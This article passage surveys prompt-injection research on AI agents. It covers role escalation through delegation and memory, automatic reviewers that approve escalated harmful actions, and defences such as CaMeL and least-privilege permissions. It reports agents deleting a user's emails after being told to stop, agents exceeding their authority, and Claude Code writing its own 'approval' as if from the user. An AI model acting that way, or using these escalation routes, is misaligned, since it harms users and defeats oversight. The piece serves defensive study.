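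The server knows which text came from a tool, so it can prevent special tokens in that text from being recognized. Zhan and colleagues wrote an encoder that does this for all untrusted text. On 57 ordinary AgentDojo tasks, agents completed 69.0% with the encoder and 64.9% without it, but the test could reliably detect only a difference of about 14 points. A comparison of tokens gives better evidence that the encoder does little harm to ordinary work. It changed no tokens in 545 harmless AgentDojo tool outputs, and it can't affect a model's work when the model receives the same tokens.

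The encoder doesn't stop a model from treating an imitation marker made of ordinary tokens as real. When Zhan and colleagues let the attacker search for alternative spellings of the markers, the best attack on Llama-3.1 succeeded 92.2% of the time with the encoder and 98.0% without it. On GLM-4.5, it succeeded 70.4% of the time with the encoder and 72.0% without it. A fixed set of six alternative spellings succeeded only 53% of the time on Llama-3.1 and 26% on GLM-4.5, so the encoder mainly protects against attackers who don't adapt.

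### When the software assigns the wrong role

An agent's own software can also give untrusted text a higher role. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this instruction privilege escalation. The paper ranks text at three levels: tool, user, and anything placed above the user, such as a system prompt. Escalation happens when the software presents text at a higher level than it had when it first reached the agent.

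Researchers tested six coding agents against attacks with 13 harmful goals, including stealing a key, deleting a database and opening remote access to the computer. The user made a harmless request to set up a small to-do application. The attacker controlled only files in the project, which the agent read through its tools. Text in those files led the main agent to delegate a harmful step to a second agent, and the software delivered that step as a user message.

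The attack achieved all 13 goals on all six agents. For comparison, He and colleagues also left the harmful request in a file and added either imitation reasoning or an imitation of the chat format. Neither imitation achieved any goals on five of the agents. On the sixth, Gemini CLI, the imitation reasoning achieved four goals and the imitation chat format achieved three.

"All 13" means that each goal was achieved at least once in up to ten attempts. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, succeeded on every attempt, while Anthropic's Claude Code succeeded on 32% of attempts and needed about three per goal. Most failures came before the escalation. Once the harmful step had reached a second agent as a user message, it succeeded at least 87% of the time in every set-up.

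The failed imitations seem to conflict with the high ratios that Edelman and colleagues found, and both studies included Claude Opus 4.8. This could be because Edelman and colleagues imitated a longer stretch of conversation, or because the agents in the coding tests could read the malicious code for themselves. The failures do show that the success rates Ye and colleagues measured don't apply to every current agent.

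Delegating a request changed the outcome in one pair of runs. In one run, GPT-5.5 in Codex read a request to start a server, inspected the server's code, found that the server would let outsiders run commands, and refused. In the other, the main agent delegated the same request to a second agent running the same model, and the second agent started the server.

He and colleagues attribute the reversal to the change of role. That is probably part of the cause, but delegation changes other things too. The second agent began a fresh conversation without the file that contained the attacker's instructions, and it ran the server without inspecting it. A cleaner test would give the second agent the same fresh conversation, with the task marked as coming from another agent instead of the user.

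Three of the six agents offer automatic permission review, in which another model checks each proposed action. The review blocked every attack that stayed in a tool result, but after escalation, the attacks achieved all 13 goals on all three agents. In the server case, the reviewer rated the action high-risk but approved it because "the user explicitly approved this exact action." The transcript it checked for approval labelled the first agent's words as the user's.

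Besides delegating, some agents can store a goal to keep working on or schedule a task for later, and the software then returns the stored text as a user message. He et al. tested four such routes in three agents, and all 13 goals succeeded through each route. In Claude Code, the reviewer never sees the text of a scheduled task, so it can't check where the task came from.

Models don't always follow text in a higher role, however. The researchers also got agents to install a definition for a new helper agent, which the software then loaded as that helper's system prompt. When the prompt described the harmful behaviour openly, the attack succeeded in 55 of 117 combinations of goal and set-up, and Claude Code refused every time. When the prompt only pointed to a separate script, the attack succeeded in all 117. The model's judgment of the content still offers some protection, but only when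 the harm is visible in what it reads.

### Notes and summaries that outlast their source

A web page normally disappears from an agent's context when the agent restarts, but a saved note often comes back, because many agents load their memory files automatically at the start of each session. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes each source of text by its content, role and scope, which can be one session, one project or all of a user's projects. Untrusted text can gain authority by moving to a higher role, and can affect more sessions or projects by moving to a wider scope.

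They examined 12 widely used agent programs, including Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and found 282 sources of context that an attacker could exploit in one of these ways. These included memory files and even directory names. The makers of Codex and Gemini CLI have since released versions meant to reduce the problem.

He and colleagues found that programs differ in how much authority they give a project's instruction file, AGENTS.md. Codex places it at the user level, while Kimi and OpenCode place it above the user. A team that switches from Codex to Kimi or OpenCode can therefore raise the file's authority without editing it.

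When a saved note conflicts with the user's current instruction, the model is unlikely to tell the user. In Laddha and colleagues' WhoWins tests, a keyword search found that models flagged the conflict or hedged in at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of two competing instructions.

Condensing a long conversation can also lose an instruction that did come from the user. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a February 2026 incident in which Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told. The agent appears to have lost the second instruction while fitting a large inbox into its context. It began deleting emails and continued after Yue told it to stop.

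When Yue later asked whether it remembered the rule, the agent replied that it did and that it had broken the rule. This reply is weak evidence that the rule was still in the agent's context, because Yue's question mentioned the rule. A record of what the model received before each deletion would show whether the rule was missing from its context or the model had ignored it.

### Agents that answer for the user

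Some agents have also treated their own words as the user's, with no attacker involved. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer describes asking the agent for the five worst errors in a draft article. It found them, then generated a message saying the errors were intentional and the agent should publish the draft. It did so and later insisted that Dwyer had written the message.

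A follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026), collected similar reports from other people. In one, Claude asked whether it should commit its progress and treated its own question as the user's approval. Young reported on the forum LessWrong that Claude Code, while monitoring training runs on its own, sometimes wrote itself a message beginning with "Human:" and then acted on it. Young saw this with both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

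It isn't clear whether the models or the surrounding software caused these errors. Dwyer at first suspected that the software was labelling the model's reasoning as user text. Readers then reported similar behaviour in other interfaces, including ChatGPT's, often when a conversation was near its maximum length.

If the software put a genuine user marker in front of the model's words, the model followed the marker correctly. If the model typed the label inside its own message, it mistook its own imitation for a real marker, which would fit the finding that ordinary text resembling a marker can override a real one. The token sequence from one of these sessions would show which happened, but screenshots don't include it. The reports also can't show how common the problem is, since people mostly notice it when the agent gives itself permission to do something harmful.

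An older complaint, *Claude 3.7 again thinking I'm showing it information*, describes a search assistant that treated its own search results as material from the user. The model may have made an error, but if the assistant's software put search results into user messages, the model may have been following the role label on them.

### Controls that don't depend on the model

The surrounding software can detect where text came from much more easily than the model can. It fetched the museum's page, passed the booking task from one agent to the other, and can detect whether anyone typed a message. An agent loses this information when its software passes text to the model without a record of its origin.

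If a model never learned to tell sources apart, escaping, safer tokenization and training on the instruction hierarchy would offer little protection, because each leaves the final decision to the model. A role probe would raise alarms too often to be of much use. The only controls that would still work are those that limit what the agent can do, regardless of who it identifies as the sender.

One approach is to attach a record of origin to every piece of text and carry it through each rewriting. The simplest safe rule gives a model's output the lowest level of anything the model had read:

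$$\text{level(output)} = \min\big(\text{level(input}_1),\ \text{level(input}_2),\ \dots\big)$$

The second agent would then receive the booking task marked as partly derived from a web page, so a permission reviewer wouldn't mistake it for the user's own words. But under this rule, once the first agent has read even one web page, nothing it writes counts as the user's wish, including the booking the user asked for. Asking the model to sort out which parts came from the user would bring back the original problem.

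An agent can avoid this by deciding on its steps before it reads anything untrusted. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system built on this principle. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted text but has no tools and can only return values for the program to use. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a set of rules before each tool call.

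For the museum trip, the program might fetch the page, have the second model extract Saturday's closing time, book two tickets, and email the time to the friend. Even if the page also contained an order to forward the user's inbox and the second model tried to obey it, the program would have no step that forwards an inbox, and the second model could not add one. A rule could also block the email if the recipient's address came from the web page instead of the user's contacts.

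CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without this protection. The design suits tasks whose steps are clear from the request and is a poor fit for requests like "do whatever this email asks", where the untrusted text has to determine the steps. It also can't correct false information in the text, so if the page gives the wrong closing time, the friend will receive the wrong time.

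Limiting an agent's permissions is simpler and doesn't require redesigning it. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) notes that in agents such as OpenClaw, which run on the user's computer, every stage has the same rights as the whole agent. A mistake made while reading an email can therefore lead to any action the agent can take, such as running a command or using a stored password.

Yue's agent needed only to read the inbox and suggest deletions. With read-only access, it couldn't have deleted anything, whether it had lost the rule, ignored it or mistaken someone else's words for permission. The same limit would help with failures unrelated to sources. According to SmarterArticles, researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found in October 2026 that agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of test runs. With this limit, however, the user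 has to delete the emails or grant the extra permission when it is needed.

For actions an agent must be able to take, such as paying for the tickets, the software can ask the user first. This works only if the model can't answer for the user. An agent that looks for a "yes" in the conversation can find one in its own words, as Claude apparently did, or in a delegated task, as the automatic reviewers did. A button in the interface avoids both problems because no text in the conversation can produce a click.

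Automatic review does somewhat better when it examines what an action would do instead of who asked for it. Codex's reviewer inspects newly added code and how it behaves. In tests where a helper's system prompt pointed to a harmful script, this review reduced the attack's success rate per attempt from 100% to 72%, though the attacks eventually achieved every goal.

He and colleagues didn't measure how often a human check would interrupt ordinary work, and people who see too many requests may start approving them without reading. It makes sense to request approval only for actions where a mistake would be serious or hard to undo, and to include any information the software has about their origin. For example, the request could read "Send the tickets to this address, which came from a web page?" instead of "Send the tickets?" so that the user can check the address.
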